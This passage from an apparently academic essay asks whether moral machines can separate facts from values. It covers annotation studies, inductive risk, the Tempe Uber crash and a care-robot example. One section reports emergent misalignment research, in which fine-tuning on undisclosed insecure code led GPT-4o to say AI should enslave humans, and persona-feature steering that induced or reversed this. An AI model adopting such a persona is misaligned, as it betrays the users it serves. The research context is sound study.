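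Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who collects "facts" first and decides what to use them for later. "Large" has no fixed boundary, and people seem to move the boundary when something depends on it. A designer could avoid this by writing a weight into the rule, such as 25 kilograms, and having the learned system estimate each dog's weight. This keeps the value judgement in the rule, where people can argue about it. This is harder to do for "appears aggressive". Similarly, among Kim and colleagues' test propositions, whether shops would lock up their watches has a fairly clear answer, but whether a patient had a realistic alternative to consenting does not.

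Language models can show a similar gap, which matters if designers use them instead of people to label data. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) compares models' descriptive and normative verdicts on the same scenarios, counting each verdict as "equal" or "non-equal". For one model, Qwen3-32B, the two verdicts differed in 36 per cent of scenarios. The differences went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so a designer who compared only the totals would have seen a gap of just 6 points.

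### What a label records

Annotators also disagree even when they answer the same question. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset creators should decide in advance whether to encourage this disagreement. In *descriptive* annotation, they encourage annotators to give their own opinions. The labels then work like a detailed survey, which is what a researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs. In *prescriptive* annotation, they write down one view in a set of guidelines and ask every annotator to apply it, as a company needs to do when enforcing its own policy.

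To show the difference, they had 60 people, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
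| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators agreed when they were given detailed guidelines, but not when they were given a short definition. The 93.7 per cent agreement does not show that hatefulness is a plain fact that careful people can observe, because the annotators could have agreed just as well while applying a bad definition. Whoever wrote the guidelines had made the value judgement in place of the annotators. Kim and colleagues would want this, because other people can read the guidelines and object to them.

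Some of the judgement stays with the annotators, however. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that no guidelines cover every case, so annotators still have to use their own judgement, and their biases can persist. They cite research showing that annotators who are not black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Targeted instructions reduced racial bias in such labels but did not remove it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each label, since this information is otherwise lost. Anyone who disputed a label could then see whether the guideline or the annotator was at fault.

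Balagopalan and colleagues class both kinds of annotation as "descriptive" because neither asks annotators to decide whether a post breaks a policy. This use of the word can be confusing, since "This post is hateful" is at least partly evaluative. As with Delphi's verdicts, only a report of how many annotators called the post hateful would be purely descriptive.

### How sure a detector should be

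An older argument applies to any factual claim, not only to those with vague or loaded words such as "large" and "hateful". Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

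Rudner thought the usual arguments for values in science were too weak. One is that scientists use their values to choose which problems to study, but they make that choice before the research starts. Rudner's own argument concerns the research itself, since accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, credits Carl Hempel with the term *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

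A pedestrian detector shows how this works in a machine. Suppose the detector estimates a probability *p* that a shape ahead is a person in the car's path. Braking for nothing has a cost, c(false alarm), because it jolts the passengers and the car behind might hit them. Failing to brake for a person has a much larger cost, c(miss). If braking in time would prevent the harm, the expected costs are:

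- if the car brakes: (1 − *p*) × c(false alarm)
- if it does not brake: *p* × c(miss)

Braking is worthwhile when the first cost is smaller than the second, which happens when

*p* > c(false alarm) / (c(false alarm) + c(miss))

| How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm | The car should brake when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.5 |
| 10 times as bad | about 0.09 |
| 100 times as bad | about 0.01 |
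| 1,000 times as bad | about 0.001 |

An engineer can make a value judgement without realising it when she programs the detector to output "pedestrian" only if a pedestrian is more likely than not. If the car brakes only when it gets that output, she has treated killing someone as no worse than an unnecessary stop. If she lowers the threshold to 0.001, the car will brake roughly a thousand times for every real person among shapes with a probability of about 0.001. Anyone who finds that intolerable has to build a better detector or accept a higher risk to pedestrians.

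The same formula could explain the labels for dogs. A labeller might be 60 per cent sure that a dog is large. If she thinks both kinds of mistake are equally bad, her threshold is 0.5 and she labels the dog large. If she thinks that wrongly accusing its owner is twice as bad as missing a violation, her threshold is 2/3 and she finds no violation. She is equally sure of the dog's size in both cases.

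### Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

In Richard Jeffrey's example, a batch of polio vaccine may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence that it is safe could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe would fail one of them. If she instead reports the probability that it is safe, the doctor and the vet can each weigh that against what they stand to lose.

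Applied to the car, Jeffrey's reply means that the detector should output *p*, and a separate decision rule should contain the threshold. This is also good engineering, because the same *p* can be too low to justify an emergency stop but high enough to justify slowing gently, and engineers can change either threshold without retraining the detector. The separation also suits Kim and colleagues, because the principles would account for how bad each mistake is, and the detector would supply only a number.

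Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, so she still has to decide whether her evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his account doesn't resemble ordinary science, in which physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are.

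A neural network avoids part of Rudner's objection, because it can output a probability of 0.03 without anyone deciding to accept that number. But engineers have to accept that the detector's probabilities are reliable enough to put it on the road. How reliable they need to be depends on the threshold for braking, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose the detector outputs 0.0005 for certain shapes, but two in every thousand of them are people. This error makes no difference if the threshold is 0.5, but if it is 0.001, the car drives on when it should brake. To catch the error, engineers would need to check many thousands of such shapes, and deciding when they have checked enough raises Rudner's objection again.

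Similar judgements arise when people interpret test results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict people's life outcomes, in which the scores suggested that these are only weakly predictable. If that conclusion is wrong, governments may miss chances to help people more effectively, but if they wrongly conclude that life outcomes are highly predictable, they may waste money on algorithms that harm the people they are meant to help. Deciding how much evidence to require for either conclusion therefore involves weighing these harms against each other.

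Engineers also have to choose what data the detector learns from. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes a conflict between the quality of data and how representative it is. For a pedestrian detector, clear daytime photographs of people on crossings would be easy to label accurately. Dark photographs of people in wheelchairs or carrying boxes would be harder to label, so including them could introduce more mistakes. Leaving them out might improve the average quality of the labels, but could make the detector worse at detecting people like those in the photographs.

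Jeffrey's reply therefore removes the largest and most obvious value judgement from the detector by separating out the threshold. People still make other value judgements when they design and test the detector, but they can write these down and defend them. When the car is running, the detector can estimate probabilities without making value judgements. This works only if the hypothesis is descriptive. "There is a 70 per cent chance that the nurse was cruel" is still a moral judgement, though a cautious one. If McDowell was right that an outsider could not apply words like "cruel", a machine without moral understanding could not reliably estimate that probability either.

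### The crash in Tempe

A probability is also only as useful as the categories it applies to. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that was driving itself with a system developed by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the automated driving system could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past movements and a typical goal for that category. For example, it could predict that a bicycle in a traffic lane would keep moving along the lane. It treated objects classed as "other"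 as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted she would do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately travel along the next lane and stay still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stay still |
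| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stay still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Be directly in the car's path |

The system detected the woman in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it kept treating her as a new object while she steadily crossed the road.

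Correctly classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough. The system gave pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict that someone would cross only by continuously tracking them as a pedestrian and extrapolating from their speed. In one passage, the NTSB attributes even the misclassification to the absence of a crosswalk. In another, it says the system could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to jaywalk.

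When the system finally recognised the emergency, it waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. If maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the severity of the impact. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

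The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The system's design seems to have contained both value judgements and engineering errors, but the NTSB's findings don't settle whether it did.

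Classifying Herzberg as a vehicle was a factual error. Discarding her earlier movements looks like an engineering error, since doing so benefits nobody. The one-second delay was a value judgement of Rudner's kind, because Uber was weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of braking too late. It might have been defensible if the operator could be relied on to step in. The NTSB thought that briefly suppressing an action could be technically reasonable, but that this design reduced safety, particularly since the system would not brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

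The assumption about crosswalks is harder to classify. As a prediction it was wrong, and Uber had reason to know this. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators had met people crossing away from crosswalks, and it trained them to watch for jaywalkers. But a crosswalk also marks where people are supposed to cross. A system built on the assumption that people cross only there treats a rule about how they ought to behave as a forecast of how they will. This infers an "is" from an "ought", the reverse of the mistake that Kim and colleagues warn against. The NTSB does not explain why Uber designed the system this way, and the engineers may not have got round to jaywalkers yet. Even so, testing the car at up to 45 miles per hour before they had done so meant accepting a risk to people who cross in the wrong place.

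Jeffrey's reply would not have solved this problem. Even with a perfectly calibrated probability that the object was a bicycle, the system would still have expected it to travel along the lane. For deciding whether to brake, a better category might have been "something that a collision could injure", which would have covered Herzberg whether she was walking, riding a bicycle or pushing one. A machine could learn to recognise such things without knowing why injuries matter, but its designers would need to know that to have a reason for choosing this category over one that sorts objects by how they usually move.

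After the crash, Uber let the system predict that pedestrians would cross anywhere and made it keep a record of an object's movements when the classification changed. These changes corrected how the system represented the facts. Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, which changed how the system balanced braking unnecessarily against braking too late. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. Uber reported that removing the delay had not caused more false alarms, although by then it was testing its cars at no more than 25 miles per hour.

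## Whether language models keep description and evaluation apart

Uber's car could sort what it detected into only four categories, whereas a language model can answer questions about sirens, shop locks or a patient's recovery in ordinary words. Anyone building a hybrid system today would therefore probably use a language model to supply the facts. Kim and colleagues need those facts to be free of value judgements. But language models learn from text in which people describe and judge things at the same time, so a model's answer about how things are might partly reflect how people think they should be.

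### An invented hobby

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, tested this with a made-up hobby called "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 a hundred people's glubbing hours, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45, with a grade from A+ to D- beside each number. In one version more hours got better grades, in another fewer hours did, and in a control version the average got the best grade. They then asked GPT-4 either for the average or to "pick a sample number of glubbing hours", and ran each version a hundred times.

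| Which hours got the best grades | Average that GPT-4 reported | Mean of the numbers it picked |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Short | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Close to the average | 45.01 | 44.95 |

GPT-4's picks moved towards the numbers that had been given good grades. The shift was about 8.5 hours when short hours got the good grades, but less than 2 hours when long hours got them. The picks did not move significantly when the grades were random or absent. Sivaprasad and colleagues got similar results with other invented activities and with most of the other models they tried.

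"Pick a sample" is slightly ambiguous. Someone given a list of graded hours might assume the grades were there for a reason and pick an hour with a good grade. The shift remained even after explicit instructions to avoid the bias, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The column of reported averages may matter more to a designer. GPT-4 got the average almost exactly right in every version, so the grades did not distort its description of the data when someone explicitly asked for that statistic.

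### Questions about real life

In the glubbing experiment, the researchers supplied the ideal. To test whether models also use ideals they weren't given, they asked each model three questions about each of 500 familiar quantities. For television, they asked how many hours a person watches a day on average, how many hours would be ideal, and "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?", which looks like a request for a fact.

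They dropped 56 of the quantities for GPT-4, because the prompts failed or because its average and its ideal were the same. For 304 of the remaining 444, or 68 per cent, its answer to the plain question fell on the ideal side of its own average. Chance would give about 50 per cent. The study covered fifteen models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families, and for five Llama models it compared the version that had only learnt to predict text with the version that developers had further trained to follow instructions:

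| Model | Answers on the ideal side, text prediction only | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

Only the figure of 53.9 per cent was too close to chance to be statistically significant. Instruction training increased the lean in all five pairs, but most of it was there before that training. The lean therefore seems to come largely from the text the models first learned from, not from what developers later teach them about good conduct. Larger models also tended to lean more. Sivaprasad and colleagues list the cause among the questions they have not resolved.

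These percentages show how often the answers leaned towards the ideal, not how far. Part of the lean could also come from how the quantities are distributed. If most people tell a few lies a week and a handful tell dozens, the typical person tells fewer lies than the average, and so does the ideal person. A model that gave the typical person's number would then seem to lean towards the ideal without evaluating anything. The glubbing experiment does not have this problem, because reversing the grades on the same hours reversed the shift.

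Some of the samples may not express a view about anything. An appendix to one version of the paper lists GPT-4's answers to questions like these with the randomness in its output turned off. It answered 3 to most of them, including the number of lies told in a week and the percentage of students who cheat in an exam, and 4 for the number of calories a person eats in a day. A model that gives 4 for calories is probably just producing small numbers, so the 3 for cheating may not express a view either, even though it falls between GPT-4's average of 64% and its ideal of 0%. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes a fault of this general kind to instruction training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama models' samples leaned toward the ideal even before instruction training.

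The researchers also had GPT-4 play a doctor who estimates how many weeks a patient needs to recover. In 26 of 35 cases, its estimate differed from the average it gave separately in the direction of the ideal, which was usually shorter. This shows that two ways of asking for what sounds like the same fact can get different answers. A ward that planned its beds around the wrong one might send people home too early. The study doesn't show that the recovery times were wrong, because the estimates and the averages both came from GPT-4 and the researchers used no hospital records.

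The researchers' summary of *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) advises practitioners to treat raw samples as "opinions with a moral tilt" and to add a step that corrects for the tilt. A designer could often more simply ask the model for the average or the spread of cases, and never for "the number".

### What people mean by normal

People do something similar. In *Normality* (2017), Bear and Knobe asked 92 people about twenty quantities, such as hours of television or calories. A third of them estimated the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount, and a third said what amount was normal. Participants put the average at about four hours of television a day but the normal amount at about three. The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal for 70 per cent of the quantities, compared with the third expected by chance. Averages contributed most to predicting what people called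 normal, but adding ideals improved the prediction.

Bear and Knobe deliberately chose quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so the result doesn't show how often the two differ in ordinary life. But they think the effect goes beyond the word "normal". In an earlier experiment by other researchers, participants who read that half the children in a fire had died and half had survived were more willing to agree that "many" had died than that "many" had survived. Bear and Knobe suggest that people judge whether something is many, or large, by comparing it with what they consider normal, and that their idea of normal already includes a view of what is good. This may be another reason labellers' standard for a "large" dog changed when a rule depended on it.

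"Normal" is therefore a bad word to use in a test proposition. If a designer asks whether drivers would respond normally to a siren, the answer may describe how good drivers respond. In *The Average Isn't Normal*, Knobe (2022) argues that scientists' frequent use of the plain statistical average is surprising, given how readily people think in terms of the normal, and he explains it through the history of nineteenth-century science. On this view, people had to work to develop a value-free notion of what is typical, and GPT-4's accurate averages suggest that language models can use it too.

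The glubbing experiment itself was modelled on a study of 1,200 people, who saw a hundred graded amounts of "flubbing" and reported the first number that came to mind. Their numbers also moved towards the good grades. According to Sivaprasad and colleagues, the formula that best fitted people's answers made the chance of a number x coming to mind proportional to

p(x) × e^v(x)

where p(x) is how common the number is and v(x) is how good it is. If two amounts are equally common and one is better by 1 on the scale of v, it is about 2.7 times as likely to come to mind.

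This formula mixes description and evaluation in every answer but has a separate term for each. So an answer that is "part descriptive and part prescriptive" is what we would expect from somebody who has both parts and combines them. Such an answer gives little support to McDonald, whose argument requires that concepts such as *person* can't be divided into the two parts. It is still a practical problem for Kim and colleagues, because their machine would receive the combined answer unless somebody asked for the descriptive part.

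A designer also can't assume that a model leans in the direction its users would. Across forty quantities from the research on people, the size and direction of GPT-4's shifts had almost no correlation with people's (−0.02). GPT-4's ideals were also stricter, with zero as the ideal for 19 quantities, whereas people gave zero for only one. People's ideal percentage of high-school students who drink under age averaged 13.71, and GPT-4's was zero.

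### Flawed code and bad advice

Other research has found that training a model to do one narrow task badly can change its values. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with code that contains a security flaw and doesn't mention it. They then asked the model about other things, such as what to do when bored or what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave human beings, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

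Two controls help to explain this. Training on secure code did not have the effect, so more practice at programming was not the cause. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same flawed code did not make the model misaligned.

The second control matters for the dispute about facts and values. The code is the same in both datasets, but in one the programmer betrays a trusting user and in the other she helps a teacher. The model apparently carried the betrayal over to other subjects, not the flaws in the code. A model that could not distinguish the two cases would have changed in the same way on both datasets.

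*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, extended the finding to many subjects other than programming. Models trained on incorrect answers in these subjects also became misaligned more generally, including models that had never had safety training. This should concern anyone who plans to train a fact module on specialised data. A hospital that used records full of bad medical advice, for example, might get a model that has worse values and also gives worse medical advice.

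But bad advice can be harmful as well as false. Telling a driver that his worn brakes are fine puts him in danger. The effect disappeared when the request for insecure code was harmless, so false statements that wrong nobody, such as the wrong date for a battle, might affect a model's values much less. The experiments therefore connect a model's values more clearly to harmful answers than to its beliefs about the world.

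The OpenAI researchers trace the change to what they call misaligned persona features. A feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity, and researchers can steer the network by strengthening or weakening that pattern while it runs. Steering one feature, which they associate with a "toxic persona", was particularly effective at making models more or less misaligned. This feature sometimes predicted misalignment before it appeared in a model's answers, so a designer could use such a feature as an early warning. Training on a small amount of harmless data, even data unrelated to ethics, could also reverse the misalignment.

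Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in four models. By steering one feature at a time, they could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, or bring a misaligned model almost back to its starting rate of misaligned answers. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and kept finding stories of villains, domination and harmful power.

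This suggests an ordinary explanation. In fiction, a character who secretly sabotages somebody's work often turns out to want power as well, so a model that learns to produce the sabotage may also produce the rest of the character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by identifying the relevant pattern before any harmful training takes place. If fictional villains had always been careful about computer security, flawed code would be weaker evidence of villainy, and training on it might do less damage. The link between bad code and bad values comes from what people have written, and doesn't show that either concept contains the other.

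The damage also varies by question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that after narrow training, models answer some questions much worse than others, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the training partly predicts how aligned its later answer will be. The researchers tried different learning schedules but didn't find a good one for teaching the narrow task equally well with less general harm. A designer who retrains a fact module therefore needs to retest it on the moral questions that matter for its job, because a good average score could hide a bad answer about consent.

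### Separate directions for truth and value

Researchers can also look for a division between facts and values inside a network. As a model reads a sentence, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers. A *probe* is a weighted sum of those numbers, trained to detect something such as whether the sentence is true. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark trained probes for truth. By shifting the numbers along the direction defined by a probe's weights, they got a model to treat some false statements as true.

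Suppose t is the direction for truth and m is a direction that someone has found in the same way for moral value. Moving the network by an amount α along t changes the moral score to

m · (h + αt) = m · h + α(m · t)

If the two directions are at right angles, m · t is zero and the moral score does not change. If they overlap, changing what the network treats as true also changes what it treats as good, at least in that layer. Even when the directions are at right angles in one layer, later layers could combine them, so a proper test would shift each direction in turn and check the model's answers to both factual and moral questions. The steering experiments on personas do only part of this, because a misalignment rate of 62 per cent does not show whether the steered model kept its knowledge of medicine.

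The evidence on how well models keep different standards apart is mixed. *Value Entanglement* found that some models confused bad grammar with moral badness, which suggests they may also struggle with the subtler task of separating evaluation from fact. But the persona research reports a test that separates persona from writing style, which earlier work on models' internal activity had found to be entangled. Some apparent entanglement may therefore result from the method used to detect it.

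Even clear results would need careful interpretation. A network trained on old westerns might represent black hats and wickedness in nearly the same direction, but that would not make "black hat" a moral concept. Overlap between truth and goodness could likewise arise because the words for them tend to appear together in the training text.

Finding separate directions would not vindicate Hare either. Take the direction for *cruel*, c, and any other direction d of length one. Then c always splits exactly into a part along d and a remainder r:

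c = (c · d)d + r

This works whether d stands for causing pain or for vegetables. So being able to write "cruel" as a descriptive part plus an evaluative part is no evidence that the concept is made of those parts. Hare's view requires the descriptive part to pick out the cruel acts by itself, including acts unlike any in the training data. Whether it can do so is McDowell's question about the outsider again, and a probe could help answer it only if researchers tested the probe on new and difficult cases.

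A designer can use the results without settling that dispute. If truth and moral value are separable in her model, she can correct its facts with less risk of changing its values, but if they overlap, she has to check both after every change. Either way, she has to decide whether the fact module should assess the claim "The patient had a realistic alternative."

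## What each view implies for the design of a moral machine

A robot that hands out medicine could face questions about consent every evening. Suppose Margaret, who is 84 and has dementia, lives in a care home where a robot brings her a tablet that lowers her risk of a stroke. One evening she pushes it away. She says it makes her dizzy and that she is not a child. Ten minutes earlier she called the robot Peter, her brother's name. The robot could leave her alone, come back later, tell her she can't watch television until she swallows the tablet, hide it in her yoghurt, or call a nurse.

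To choose well, the machine has to determine whether Margaret's refusal is competent, whether overriding that refusal would be coercion, and whether the machine is treating her as a person. Each of these questions mixes description with evaluation. A doctor who calls her refusal incompetent is describing how her mind is working that evening and implying that other people may set the refusal aside. A designer could keep such judgements out of the learned system, define the terms in advance, let the machine learn to make the judgements, or leave them to a nurse.

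### Facts only

In a strict version of the hybrid that Kim and colleagues propose, the robot's learned system might report these facts:

- Margaret refused the tablet and said that it made her dizzy.
- She knew that the tablet was for her blood, but couldn't say what might happen without it.
- Missing one dose raises her risk of a stroke very slightly.
- Patients who find tablets in their food often stop eating it.

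The robot then applies the principles to each option. Hiding the tablet fails the autonomy principle, because Margaret plans not to take tablets that make her dizzy and can't carry out that plan if there is one in her yoghurt. Coming back later doesn't interfere with her plan and probably does at least as much good as giving up, so the robot comes back at nine.

That seems right for Margaret. But suppose a man with a high fever refuses an antibiotic because he believes he is on a ship and the nurse is trying to sell him something. He has a plan too, and his reasons would make sense if he were on a ship. The facts about what he said and believes do not settle whether his refusal should count. An engineer could protect only the plans of patients who score at least 20 on a memory test, but choosing 20 means deciding whom the staff may override. If she puts that number in the learned system,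 the system will contain some of the normative judgment that Kim and colleagues wanted to keep out of it.

A nurse could find a factual mistake by comparing the robot's record with what happened. A badly chosen cut-off would be harder to notice, because every fact in the record could be correct. The design also treats contested cases like any others. If Margaret's daughter and doctor disagree about what respect for Margaret requires, the robot still applies its principles to the facts and reaches a verdict.

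In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) built a working version of the part of a moral machine that applies principles. She took Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, and added it as an axiom to a logic of obligation. She then used Isabelle, a program that finds and checks proofs, to work out whether actions are forbidden, permitted or obligatory. She represents an action by a *maxim*, which contains the circumstances, the act and the goal. Her version of the formula forbids a maxim if acting on it would no longer achieve the goal once everyone adopted the maxim.

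This lets the system distinguish lies from jokes. Both involve knowingly saying something false, but only the liar needs somebody to believe it. Singh adds the assumption that nobody would believe a statement if everyone lied about it, and Isabelle proves that lying is forbidden and joking is permitted. Writing the theory in logic also led her to discover that the formula is inconsistent unless it excludes empty maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast."

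Singh wrote eight tests of how faithfully a system follows Kantian ethics, one of which is that obligations never contradict each other. Her system passed all eight. An earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the logic without any Kantian axiom passed none. But she checked her system against these tests while she was building it, so the result is better evidence that the system matches her reading of Kant than that its verdicts are right.

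In Margaret's case the verdict would depend on the maxim's wording. "When a patient refuses a tablet, hide it in her food so that she takes it" probably fails, because patients would start to check their food. "When a patient *does not understand what she is refusing*, hide it in her food so that she takes it" might pass, because many such patients would never notice. So somebody has to decide whether Margaret understands before Isabelle can prove anything useful. Singh calls translating real situations into maxims an open problem, and says that choosing the morally relevant circumstances takes knowledge of the social context. She suggests that machine learning might supply the maxims, but then a learned system would determine which description of Margaret matters.

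Singh automated Kant's ethics because she thought it was the most natural theory to automate, but she doesn't claim it is the best. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) is more doubtful about starting from a theory. He describes three grand challenges for building moral machines: morality is multifaceted, contentious and hard. Margaret's case illustrates all three. Her safety and her wishes both matter, her family may disagree about which matters more, and nobody could trace all the consequences of a missed tablet before bedtime.

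Stenseke argues that engineers should develop moral machines "bottom-up", paying careful attention to the human practices the machines will join, including the parts that have nothing to do with morality. An engineer who spent a week in the care home might see an experienced nurse accept Margaret's refusal, come back twenty minutes later with a biscuit, and find her willing to take the tablet. Ethical theories do not include practical details like this. But the engineer might also see another nurse hide tablets in yoghurt every night, and would still have to decide which parts of the practice to copy.

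### Definitions that people can challenge

The care home could appoint nurses, relatives, a lawyer and some people with early dementia to a committee that defines the mixed terms and publishes the definitions. They might agree on these:

- A refusal is *competent* if the patient can say what the medicine is for, gives a reason for refusing it, and still refuses twenty minutes later.
- Overriding a refusal is *coercion* if it involves force, deception, or a threat to take away something the patient would otherwise have.
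- The robot *treats a patient as a person* if it tells her the truth, asks her in words she can follow, and records her answer.

Margaret knows what the tablet is for, gives a reason, and refuses again at half past eight, so the robot records a competent refusal. It rules out the yoghurt and the threat about television, and tells her doctor that the tablets may be making her dizzy. The learned system only has to understand speech and compare two answers, because the committee made the value judgements in the definitions.

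Suppose Margaret's daughter thinks a patient is competent only if she also understands that she could have a stroke. Under that definition, Margaret's refusal would not count. The daughter can point to the sentence she wants to change, and the committee has to answer her. But the robot will keep applying that sentence until the committee changes it, even if most of the staff think the result is wrong.

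The definitions also leave some judgement to whoever applies them. For example, someone must decide whether a patient who says he won't take his tablet because it's Tuesday has given a reason. People who know that a missed dose depends on the answer may apply a stricter standard than people who are only describing what he said, as Balagopalan and colleagues found with dress codes and dogs. McDonald could also object that a robot might meet every condition in the third definition without recognising Margaret's value. That is true, and the committee would have to recognise her value itself when it chose the conditions.

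*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) describes a prototype that helps people write rules of this kind, with elderly care as one example setting. A user enters a task and some broad principles, such as beneficence and privacy. A language model drafts specific rules and gives a reason for each. The user can edit or delete the rules, and rates the importance of the ethical features they involve, such as dishonesty, from 1 to 5. The language model then turns the rules into code for a planning program, and the user checks the code. Finally, the user sees the plan that follows these rules beside one made without them.

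When Zhong and colleagues tested the underlying method with a DeepSeek model, it generated code successfully 82.2 per cent of the time. They call their results promising rather than exceptional, and acknowledge that the experts they want to help are unlikely to know the planning language. A nurse might see that a rule about coercion was wrong but miss the same mistake in code, while a programmer might understand the code but not see that the rule was wrong.

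### Who checks the translation

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested a more automatic method on 103 short arguments, 47 of which use patterns typical of bioethics. Each argument has premises, a conclusion, and an explanation of how the premises support the conclusion. The method has four steps:

1. A language model translates the whole argument into logic.
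2. The system checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises do not contradict one another.
3. Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion.
4. If the proof fails, the language model learns which step failed and revises the explanation, up to three times.

The best combination paired GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with a logic that has a built-in rule that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. It produced a valid explanation for 80 of the 103 arguments (78 per cent). Ordinary first-order logic, which has no such rule, did worse overall but best on common-sense reasoning.

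In one of the arguments, which is close to Margaret's case, a patient severely confused by a fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. The premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that one ought to treat him. Isabelle could not prove this from the original explanation, so GPT-4o added what was missing. In one logic it added that the duty to give life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous, and in another that such a refusal is not a valid reason against treatment.

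Both additions may be correct, but they are moral claims, and GPT-4o made them because the proof needed them to reach a conclusion fixed from the start. A successful run therefore shows that the conclusion follows from the revised explanation, not that anyone should accept the explanation. GPT-4o could perhaps have found equally valid premises for leaving the patient alone. Farjami and colleagues say they did not evaluate whether the revisions were the most natural from the point of view of human reasoning. The original explanation had already moved from "severely confused" to "without mental competence", the mixed judgement that would be hardest for a care robot to make.

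A formal reasoner can check whether a conclusion follows from some formulas, but not whether the formulas mean what a nurse wrote. Suppose she writes "Declined tablet, ?confused", where the question mark shows that she isn't sure. If a language model translates this as "The patient was confused", the proof assistant Isabelle could validly prove that the robot may override the refusal. *CPUNeSy* (2026), which combines language models with formal checks on legal and medical problems, warns that a model can misread a clinical note even when the inference from it passes verification.

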